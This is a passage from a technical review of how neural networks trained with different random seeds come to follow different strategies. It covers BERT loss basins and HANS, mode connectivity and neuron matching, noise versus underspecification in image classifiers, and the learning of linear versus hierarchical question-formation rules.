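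The F1 score penalizes both missed duplicates and false alarms, and the Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

The evidence from these tasks is weaker than the evidence from MNLI. On QQP, the clusters' mean ID scores differ by seven of the larger cluster's standard deviations, while their mean PAWS-QQP scores differ by only 2.4, a gap of 0.012. Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture what distinguishes the clusters. The CoLA result depends on a single run, which would have had a 1 in 48 chance of coming first if basins had nothing to do with OOD performance. The researchers had also chosen the CoLA training script because it produced more pronounced barriers.

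### Testing the claim

One older idea is that networks in wide, flat minima generalize better than those in sharp ones. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around a run's weights. This measure predicted lexical overlap accuracy poorly, and much worse than cluster membership did.

The clusters might instead separate better networks from worse ones, because the larger cluster is also half a percentage point more accurate on MNLI, or about 49 of the 9,815 development pairs. Juneja and colleagues reply that even the best of the 12 runs was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on lexical overlap, but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. Comparing the means gives the opposite result, with a difference of 2.5 standard deviations on MNLI and 1.9 on lexical overlap. The reversal on constituent pairs answers the objection better, since a network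 that was merely worse overall shouldn't do better on them. Another complication is that they measured the convexity gaps and the ID accuracy on the same development set.

The Euclidean distance between two runs is a simpler measure than the convexity gap and worked about as well. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights, and computing it needs no data. It produced strong clusters and predicted behavior on HANS, while plain barrier height reached a correlation of only 0.49. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force runs apart, and that the resulting distance may matter most for the strategy.

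They checked whether the convexity gap depends only on distance. The slope of the gap against distance differed within and between clusters, which suggests that something besides distance matters, but the two sets of pairs overlapped a good deal. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barriers were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general. The BERT results can't establish that the rise in loss is what separates the strategies.

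The basins are also connected. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The HANS loss rose to a peak along these paths, so a network could move through a range of worse strategies while its ID loss barely changed. OOD loss can also improve along such a path. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a path of several straight segments between two language models trained with different optimizers (the rules for turning gradients into weight changes). The barrier on the training source stayed small, while the loss on another dataset was lower than the weighted average of the losses at the ends.

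Training won't necessarily follow a low-loss path between basins. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that training can remain confined to one part of a connected low-loss region. It reports that the curvature of the loss changes along paths where the loss itself hardly changes, and attributes the confinement to "entropic barriers".

In the QQP experiment, Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps at three stages of fine-tuning, and runs seemed to get trapped. Some runs near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one, but runs near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center, so further training probably wouldn't have changed their group.

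This may make it possible to predict a run's strategy before training ends. Convexity gaps on the training data were also related to lexical overlap accuracy, so the measurement may not need held-out examples. Unlike the activation distances that Ding and colleagues used, the clustering doesn't require a run with a known HANS score, though researchers still have to test a few runs to learn how each cluster behaves. However, Juneja and colleagues didn't test how accurately early clusters predict the behavior of new runs.

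Replacing BERT with RoBERTa was one of two changes to the procedure that removed most of the clustering. The RoBERTa runs showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT runs. Large barriers can therefore occur without dividing the runs into distinct groups.

The other change was to train BERT's output layer first, with the pretrained weights frozen, and then the whole network. Training that layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should begin the second stage from about the same place. The convexity gaps became much smaller, with only a slight outlier remaining, but the distribution of lexical overlap accuracy changed little. This fits the estimate above that most of the spread isn't due to the division into two basins.

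### Image classifiers and the order of neurons

These results surprised researchers because earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that training usually leads to a single basin. Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images. When they made the copies at the very start, the error midway along the line between the copies' final weights rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. Copies made after 3% of training for a small network (ResNet-20) or 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50) ended up with linear mode connectivity, so the choice of basin was settled early in training.

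The hundred BERT runs ended in more than one basin, even though they shared their pretrained weights. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that the pretrained weights determine the basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pretrained classifiers on chest X-rays, photographs and sketches. They found no barrier between two runs that started from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between runs trained from scratch, even with the same random starting weights. Juneja and colleagues conclude from the BERT runs that fine-tuning a pretrained network may tend to end in one of a small set of basins instead of always the same one.

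Networks with different starting weights need a further step before a barrier between them means much, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

With weights (1, −1), the network returns the absolute value of x. With weights (−1, 1) it does the same, because the two neurons have only swapped places. The average of the two networks has weights (0, 0) and returns 0 for every input, so the straight line between them has a loss barrier even though they compute the same function. Swapping the neurons of one network removes the barrier.

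Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order account for nearly all barriers between ordinarily trained image classifiers, so correctly reordering one network's neurons would probably remove the barrier. A ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible reorderings, far too many to try.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to search for a good matching between the neurons of two networks. Their weight-matching method works on one layer at a time, pairing each neuron in network A with one in network B so that the weights agree as closely as possible while the other layers' pairings stay fixed. It repeats this until the pairings stop changing. After matching, the barrier between two wide ResNet-20 networks was zero on the image dataset CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove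 it.

The evidence for a single basin is strongest for very wide networks. Kiss and colleagues trained a hundred ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths and found that, at the standard width and twice that width, loss barriers between networks remained large even after matching their neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a suitable reordering doesn't prove that none exists, so the single-basin conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic size. They also constructed weight settings that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training doesn't produce them. Any tendency toward one basin must therefore come from the training procedure and not from the network's design alone.

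Juneja and colleagues applied these matching methods to neurons within each of BERT's attention heads, the units that let the network relate one word to another. The best match left every neuron where it was, as expected for runs that share nearly all their starting weights. A simple reordering of neurons is therefore unlikely to explain the barriers.

However, they didn't rule out every equivalence. For BERT models pretrained from different random weights, *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) reports the lowest barriers when whole attention heads could also be swapped, though this probably matters less when runs start from the same pretrained network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) considers a wider class of weight changes that don't affect a network's outputs. Kiss and colleagues credit it with the first demonstration of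 linear mode connectivity for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Such a change might still lower the barriers among the hundred runs.

It is also unclear why text and image classifiers should differ. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may depend mostly on local textures and curves, whereas a grammatical analysis has to fit a whole sentence. They also say researchers may yet find separate basins in image classification by looking for different responses to misleading features.

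### Whether a barrier implies a different mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjectured that any two trained networks are "mechanistically dissimilar" if they can't be connected by a straight line of low loss, even after allowing for symmetries like neuron order. Their definition of similarity uses a set of changes to the input, such as replacing the background of a photograph. A network is invariant to a change if the change doesn't increase its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes.

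Despite its name, this definition compares strategies and not internal computations, because it concerns only how a network responds to inputs.

To test the conjecture, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box's position and largely ignored the pictured object. On ordinary data, the straight line in weight space between such a network and one trained without boxes crossed a loss barrier, even after neuron matching, but a simple curved path between them had low loss.

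They then took the networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a large step size, the fine-tuned network was separated from the original by a loss barrier and stopped relying on the box. With a small or medium step size, it usually stayed connected to the original and kept using the box when one was present. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore leave an unwanted strategy in place.

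If barriers tend to separate networks with different strategies, creating a barrier should help change a network's strategy. Lubana and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed the network across a barrier from its starting point, and another that made its internal responses more similar for images with and without the box. In one comparison, where 60% of the original training images had a box, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 23.6% when the box appeared in a random position and 83.4% when the box was correct but the picture was random. With the new method, accuracy was 73.4% and 8.8%, so the network was now using the picture. Both terms were necessary for this result, so it doesn't show that a barrier alone is enough.

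Lubana and colleagues proved the conjecture only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. They don't claim the reverse, because networks with different strategies can sometimes be linearly connected. Later papers often treat the link as established. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites Lubana and colleagues as showing that a lack of linear connectivity indicates reliance on different attributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, extends the idea to barriers between checkpoints.

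*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) shows that, without an allowance for symmetries, there can be large barriers between networks that behave very similarly. Konda trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, into two classes. All 1,225 pairs had a large barrier. Every network was about 99% accurate, but at the worst point on the line between two networks, accuracy fell to between 11% and 82%. Yet any two networks gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test curves. All 50 also concentrated their attention on the inputs at prime-number positions, and Konda's checks found the same broad structure in all of them.

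Konda didn't match the networks' neurons before interpolating, so the result doesn't contradict the conjecture. It isn't a full test of the conjecture either, because the test curves came from the same source as the training curves and the networks might behave differently on other data. But it does show that when networks start from different weights, a barrier measured without matching neurons is poor evidence that they use different strategies. The barriers among the hundred BERT runs are more informative because the runs share their pretrained weights, and because the HANS results are separate evidence that the two clusters behave differently. The barriers still don't show which attention heads or other components produce that behavior, or whether the 88 runs in the larger cluster all use the same ones.

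## How much of the spread among image classifiers is noise

The BERT runs differed too much on HANS for sampling error to explain it. Image classifiers trained with different seeds often differ in accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, so sampling error is a more plausible explanation for them. D'Amour and colleagues retrained several image classifiers and found differences on unfamiliar images, which they attributed to underspecification. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) showed that on familiar images, nearly all of the variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set.

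### Stress tests on photographs and medical images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT runs differed both in their seeds and in how their new weights were initialized (to zeros or from one of two random distributions), so seeds may not account for all of their spread.

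The two kinds of OOD test were ImageNet-C, which consists of ordinary test images with artificial damage, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy over all runs, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. The four kinds of damage are at their most severe level.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
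|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Each ImageNet-C test has 50,000 images. By the same calculation as for HANS, independent errors would give ResNet-50 a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points on pixelated images, and the observed value is about 13 times as large. For brightness, the limit is 0.22 points for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for BiT, close to the observed 0.3 and 0.2, so there was little variation beyond what noise could explain.

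Accuracy on ObjectNet also varied only slightly between networks. To check whether this spread was noise, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would vary if the errors fell on the networks at random. A spread as large as the observed one would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). On ordinary ImageNet images, the spread was not unusual by the same test (p = 0.20 and 0.47).

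The medical experiments used ten networks each. In one, the networks classified retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and the researchers tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Scores varied more between networks on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images (p = 0.007, allowing for the difference in sample size). Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

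The other group of classifiers identified skin conditions, and their accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall. Noise probably explains most of this. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images, accuracy on the resulting random subsets often varied as much as it had on skin types II, III and V (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). Only type IV stood out, with p = 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

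The effect was much larger in tumor detection. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests with real changes of data source, includes images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals. Over ten seeds, a classifier was consistently accurate on new images from the training hospitals, but at one unseen hospital its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that classifiers with 95% ID accuracy on these images scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the unseen hospital. Those classifiers also differed in design, and accuracy still varied widely even after averaging each design over ten runs, so seeds explain only part of that range.

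### Removing the noise from the spread

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To find out whether the best runs were better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second half, and the best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

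Errors on different images were also nearly independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

To separate noise from real differences, let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets image i wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and let err be the average of the eᵢ over n test images. As Zhou and colleagues did for HANS, we can split the variance of err over many runs into two sums, one of the variances for single images and one of the covariances between images. Jordan showed how to get from these to the variance of the true error rate, which is a network's average error over every image that the source could supply. In an unlimited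 supply, the chance of drawing the same image twice is negligible, so only the covariances between different images matter. The variance of the true error rate is therefore the average covariance between two randomly chosen images. To estimate it from a test set, we subtract the first sum and rescale what is left:

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(err) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ)].

On CIFAR-10, the first sum alone gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 for the total. Subtracting the variances leaves an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points for true accuracy. For networks trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimate was 0.52 points, so runs differ in quality early in training.

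Unstable fine-tuning is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, which Dodge and colleagues had also used, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences in accuracy between runs.

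Runs could follow different strategies even if the average covariance is small. If half the runs did better on images with clear outlines and half on images with clear textures, positive and negative covariances could cancel out. Jordan's check of individual pairs rules out strong effects of this kind on CIFAR-10, but weak effects spread over many images could remain.

### Why equally good runs disagree

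Jordan also explained why test accuracy varies even when the networks are equally good. The explanation relies on class-wise calibration, which other researchers had found to hold approximately for many runs of the same training procedure. Class-wise calibration means that if 70% of runs label each image in a group "cat", then 70% of the images in that group are cats.

Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and take the images that 70% of runs call cats. Suppose also that 70% of these images are cats. A randomly chosen run calls a dog a cat with probability 0.7 × 0.3 and a cat a dog with probability 0.3 × 0.7, so its error rate on these images is 0.42. For any one of the images, the variance of eᵢ over runs is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is half the error rate. The same ratio holds for any other share q, because the error rate is 2q(1 − q) and the variance is q(1 − q).

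Averaging over all images gives a simple formula. If true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of accuracy on n test images is about

err/(2n),

where err is the mean error rate. With 5% errors and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it matched the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For tasks with more than two classes, the argument gives only a minimum variance.

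Perfectly calibrated runs are right about every image on which they all agree, so they must disagree on some images unless they make no errors. Calibration also implies that two runs disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed at roughly this rate, so the disagreement isn't evidence that the classifiers had learned different rules.

Calibration doesn't hold for every population of networks. Each of the hundred BERT models got about 16% of the MNLI pairs wrong, but any two disagreed on only 7%. The ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues got 24% of the images wrong and disagreed on 16%. In both cases, the runs shared more mistakes than they would if calibration held.

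### Where the two accounts conflict

Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy, with the noise removed, varied on five test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to come from the same source. It was higher on the three sets from other sources, at 0.179 points on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R (which includes many sketch-like images) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. The variance on ImageNet-Sketch was about 57 times that on ordinary images.

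On balance, these results support D'Amour and colleagues. The case for underspecification starts from networks that perform equally well on ID data, and Jordan gives stronger evidence that they do than the original ID scores did. The two bracket rules also show that equal ID accuracy does not limit how much networks can differ OOD.

D'Amour and colleagues also analyzed a mathematical example, a network with a random first layer that training never changes. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two such networks have the same in-distribution error. Yet for either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. Because they chose the shift to harm a particular network, the example shows that such differences are possible, but not that they are common in practice.

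The disagreement is over how to interpret a raw spread. A small OOD test set will show more variation than a large ID one even if every network is equally good on both, so a larger standard deviation isn't enough to show underspecification. This objection weakens the skin-type results somewhat but doesn't affect the results for pixelated images, and D'Amour and colleagues had already tested for noise on ObjectNet and the retinal images. Even a real difference may be too small to matter. A standard deviation of 0.2 points on ObjectNet would rarely affect the choice of network, while 6.4 points at an unseen hospital could.

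Jordan also found little evidence that some seeds are better on unfamiliar images in general. Accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were weakly related (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain sketches. Every other pair among the five test sets had an R² below 0.01.

Researchers don't know why the variance rises on unfamiliar images. Jordan favors an explanation that others worked out for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If a feature never appears in the training data, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. That value affects the output when the feature appears in a test. The ImageNet results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because Jordan didn't compare runs with the same starting weights.

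Later studies still have difficulty separating noise from real differences. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models, assuming that changing the seed gives a standard deviation of one point regardless of test-set size. On that assumption, no test set is large enough to establish that one trained model is better than another by one point. But that figure comes from tests on 16 to 188 cases, so it probably includes noise that a larger test would remove. They acknowledge that their results may overstate the problem for large test sets.

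Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied the split-half test to a different property, certified robustness, which is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no tiny change to the pixels, up to a chosen size, would alter the network's answer. Across ten classifiers of handwritten digits, the standard deviation was 0.06 points for accuracy but 29 points for certified robustness at one size of change. The networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the next 50, with a correlation above 0.96, so these differences weren't noise. But the program had five minutes for each proof, so some networks may have been easier to verify rather than more robust.

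The correlation was as low as 0.31 for ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars. Le and Cao doubt that noise explains the variation in robustness, and expect that more test data wouldn't reduce it. They seem to be right about the digits but not about Mars. With only 100 test images, independent results could produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The Mars networks' standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of change, so much of that spread might disappear in a larger test.

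### Same or different

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. The objects were squiggly outlines, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, or photographs of real things. They trained each network on one of these four kinds and tested it on new objects of all four. A network that has learned the general relation should do well on all of them.

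The two best networks were pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions. The best was a vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on each of the other three kinds of image. The second best was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, with medians of 97.4% on new characters and 82% to 93% on the other kinds.

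The medians don't show that one of the five vision transformers and two of the five ResNets did substantially worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar kinds of object. Tartaglini and colleagues describe both distributions as bimodal, with two separate peaks. They attribute the split to the order of the training examples, because the runs started from the same pretrained weights. But each network also had a new output layer, so order is certain to be the cause only if that layer started with the same weights in every run. If order was the only cause, the explanation from logistic regression can't account for the split, because it depends on differences in the starting weights.

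A network can learn the relation and still have low accuracy. It may give identical pairs higher "same" scores than non-identical pairs but put the cutoff between the two answers in the wrong place. Vision transformers fine-tuned on handwritten characters, for example, had a median accuracy of only 55% on squiggles, but their median probability of scoring a random identical pair above a random non-identical pair was 93%. Some of the failed runs might therefore differ from the successful ones mainly in their cutoff.

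Five runs also can't establish that there are two modes. If we draw five numbers from a uniform distribution, which has no peaks, the largest gap between neighboring numbers is more than half of their full range in 50% of cases, and more than three quarters in about 6%. Tartaglini and colleagues also picked out these two cases from eight combinations of CLIP network and training set, which makes a striking gap more likely to turn up by chance. The same runs did badly on all three kinds of unfamiliar object, so test-set noise is an unlikely explanation, but the three tests still involve only five runs. The failure rate is also uncertain. One failure in five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 1% to 72%, and two in five with a rate from 5% to 85%.

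## Two grammatical rules that fit the same training sentences

Five runs are too few to show whether results fall into separate groups, but researchers have trained much larger sets of networks on question formation, a task from English grammar. The network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

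Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In this example, both rules move "does". The rules give different results when a relative clause describes the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Here the first auxiliary is "doesn't", so the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

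Both rules fit every question in the training data and the ID test. As in the bracket task, the OOD test contains only inputs on which the rules differ, so the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule 100%. A score in between means the network follows neither rule consistently. Most versions of the task have four auxiliaries, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The task comes from a debate in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure. Neural networks have no such preference built in, so they are useful for testing whether a learner needs one.

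### Twelve hundred recurrent networks

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained recurrent networks to turn some statements into questions and to copy others unchanged. They used three designs (the SRN, GRU and LSTM), each with and without attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier words. They trained each of these six kinds 100 times on each of two artificial versions of English, for 1,200 networks in all. Some of the copied statements had a relative clause on the subject, but the networks never had to turn such statements into questions during training.

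Even the best kind of network got only about 13% of the OOD questions completely right, because the networks often repeated, dropped or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of each answer, which identifies the auxiliary the network moved. GRUs without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, and GRUs with attention mostly chose the main one. Most LSTMs also chose the first auxiliary, but one LSTM with attention was almost perfect on the OOD test.

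In one of the two languages, auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"). In the other, they were words like "can" and "will", which never change. All six kinds of network chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement. Agreement links each auxiliary to its subject even when another noun stands between them, though it doesn't determine how to form a question.

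The first word of a question does not reliably show which rule a network follows, because a correct question also requires deleting the main auxiliary from its old position. GRUs with attention put the main auxiliary in front and deleted it from its old position in only 3% of their outputs. In another 24%, they put the main auxiliary in front but deleted the other one, producing questions like "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", which neither rule generates.

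A follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), compared two types of attention. The GRU's median first-word accuracy over 100 runs was 78% with the first type and 17% with the second. SRNs with the second type scored from 17% to 90%, depending only on the seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks could learn either rule. GRUs without attention reached 100% first-word accuracy on either one when the training questions unambiguously followed it. The results on ambiguous data therefore reflect which rule the networks tend to learn, rather than which rule they can represent.

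### Transformers that switch rules late in training

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly favored linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Those studies stopped when ID accuracy leveled off, but OOD accuracy can start to rise long after that. Murty and colleagues trained transformers of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers, with ten seeds per depth. At the best depth, average OOD accuracy rose from below 40% at the earlier stopping point to a little under 90% by the end of training. They called this delayed rise structural grokking, after "grokking", the name for sudden generalization long after a network has fit its training data.

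Depth strongly affected how many runs succeeded. At intermediate depths most seeds passed 80% OOD accuracy, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues also scored how closely a network's computation on a training sentence can be approximated by combining words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, as in a syntax tree. This score, which requires no OOD sentences, was highest at the depth that generalized best. But they used it to compare depths, not seeds, and all the networks developed structures close to the correct syntax, including those that failed the OOD test.

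Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that the training objective also matters. They trained five seeds with each of five objectives. Language modeling trains the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question, while the other four objectives score only its answer. Language modeling was the only objective that consistently gave high OOD accuracy across several grammatical tasks. On question formation it averaged about 75%, with some seeds reaching 100%.

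Seeds can split even more sharply without the average showing it. When Ahuja and colleagues trained 12-layer networks to predict only the words of the question, average OOD accuracy across five seeds was 60%. Three seeds scored 100%, so the other two must have scored about 0%.

They also looked for the two rules inside a single network. Partway through training, the network scored 30% on the OOD test. Without changing any weights, they searched for sets of attention heads that would follow one rule when the other heads were switched off. One set scored 100% on the OOD test. Another scored 0% on it but 100% on the ID test, as the linear rule would. They could still find both sets at the end of training, when the whole network mostly followed the hierarchical rule.

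The search used 100 OOD examples, so it might have assembled a rule that the network didn't contain. This is less likely because the search failed on untrained networks and found no linear set in networks whose training data included questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right. However, it also failed to find either rule in networks with one head per layer, even though these averaged about 70% on the OOD test. In the larger networks, at least, runs with opposite strategies may have much the same two circuits and differ in the balance between them.

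Ahuja and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar gives a simpler description of whole sentences. This may explain the average tendency, but not why networks learn the linear rule first or why different seeds lead to different rules.

### Which sentences favor which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice of rule to the statements that the networks copy. They trained six-layer transformers on several datasets, with 50 seeds for each. The datasets had the same training questions, which always fit both rules, and differed only in the copied statements. Every network reached 100% in-distribution accuracy.

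Some of the copied statements were center-embedded, meaning that a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The others were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The difference matters because a language model has to predict each word from the words before it. In a right-branching sentence, the noun just before a verb is usually its subject, so the network can get the agreement right from neighboring words. In a center-embedded sentence like "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", it must connect "are" with "keys" and ignore "cabinet". Subject-verb agreement is the same cue that made the recurrent networks more likely to choose the main auxiliary.

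| Statements that the networks copied | OOD accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| None | No run above 75% |
| Right-branching only | Typically about 25%, the level of guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Consistently 0% (linear rule) |
| 1% right-branching, 99% center-embedded | Typically much lower than with center-embedded statements only |
| Center-embedded only | Mostly high (hierarchical rule) |

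Making just 1% of the 50,000 copied statements center-embedded, or 500 sentences, led the networks to follow the linear rule, even though center embedding normally favors the hierarchical one. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the data. Right-branching statements are so similar in structure that a network can handle them without learning a general rule. A few statements with other structures make this harder, so the network learns a rule, and it learns the linear one because nearly all the data favor it.

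To test this explanation, they varied how many sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. When every copied statement had the same center-embedded structure, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that structure or a similar one, but guessed on questions with very different structures. With five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar the question was to the copied statements. A network can therefore follow a rule on only part of the OOD test, and its overall score doesn't show which part.

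A second task, changing past-tense sentences into the present tense, gave a similar result. Here the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject. On center-embedded sentences, the networks favored the hierarchical rule whatever the mix of training data. On right-branching sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", they favored it only if the training data contained enough center-embedded sentences. So with some mixes, the same networks favored different rules for different kinds of sentence.

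### Unstable training

Seeds disagreed most when the copied statements were a mixture of the two kinds. Many of these runs also kept changing during training. On the original dataset, which contained both kinds of statement, OOD accuracy first fell to 0% in every run. It then rose in many of them, often with large swings, while ID accuracy stayed steady. In some runs, OOD accuracy was still swinging at the end of training, although the step size had been shrinking throughout.

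Qin and colleagues measured this instability by the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, which they call total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is OOD accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, or about 150 in all. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of only 100/150 ≈ 0.7 points. A run that moves up or down by 15 points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 15. A network can therefore switch rules and still count as stable, provided that it doesn't keep switching.

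Every stable run in these mixtures ended with OOD accuracy of about 0% or 100%, and some mixtures produced stable runs of both kinds. Less stable runs tended to finish further from either extreme. Qin and colleagues conclude that OOD behavior stabilizes when a network adopts one rule, and that competition between the rules causes both the swings and the disagreement between seeds.

Part of the link between stability and extreme scores could come from how accuracy is measured. If a network strongly favors one auxiliary in every sentence, a small change in its weights leaves accuracy at 0% or 100%. If the two auxiliaries are nearly tied, the same change can reverse many answers. But the experiments on variety show that a network can be stable without following a general rule. Training on very few sentence structures was stable, although the networks followed neither rule consistently. Training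 on somewhat more structures was unstable, and training on many was stable again because the networks had learned a rule.

Qin and colleagues point out that the two groups are clear only when the unstable runs are left out. An unstable run's final score also depends on when training happens to stop. In the BERT experiments, choosing a better stopping time for each run barely reduced the spread on HANS, so instability probably matters more here than in those experiments. Qin and colleagues compare their two groups with the loss basins of the BERT models, but they base this comparison on accuracy, not on measurements of the loss between runs.

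### Eighty runs per setting

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as many as before. The paper also covers arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but the grammar results are the most relevant to the choice between two rules.

They varied the share of copied statements that favor the hierarchical rule. With very few such statements, average OOD accuracy was near 0%. When the share was 10%, it jumped to about 80%. Runs scored either near 0% or between 80% and 100%, so the average again described few of them. An average of about 80% means that at most about a fifth of the runs scored near 0%.

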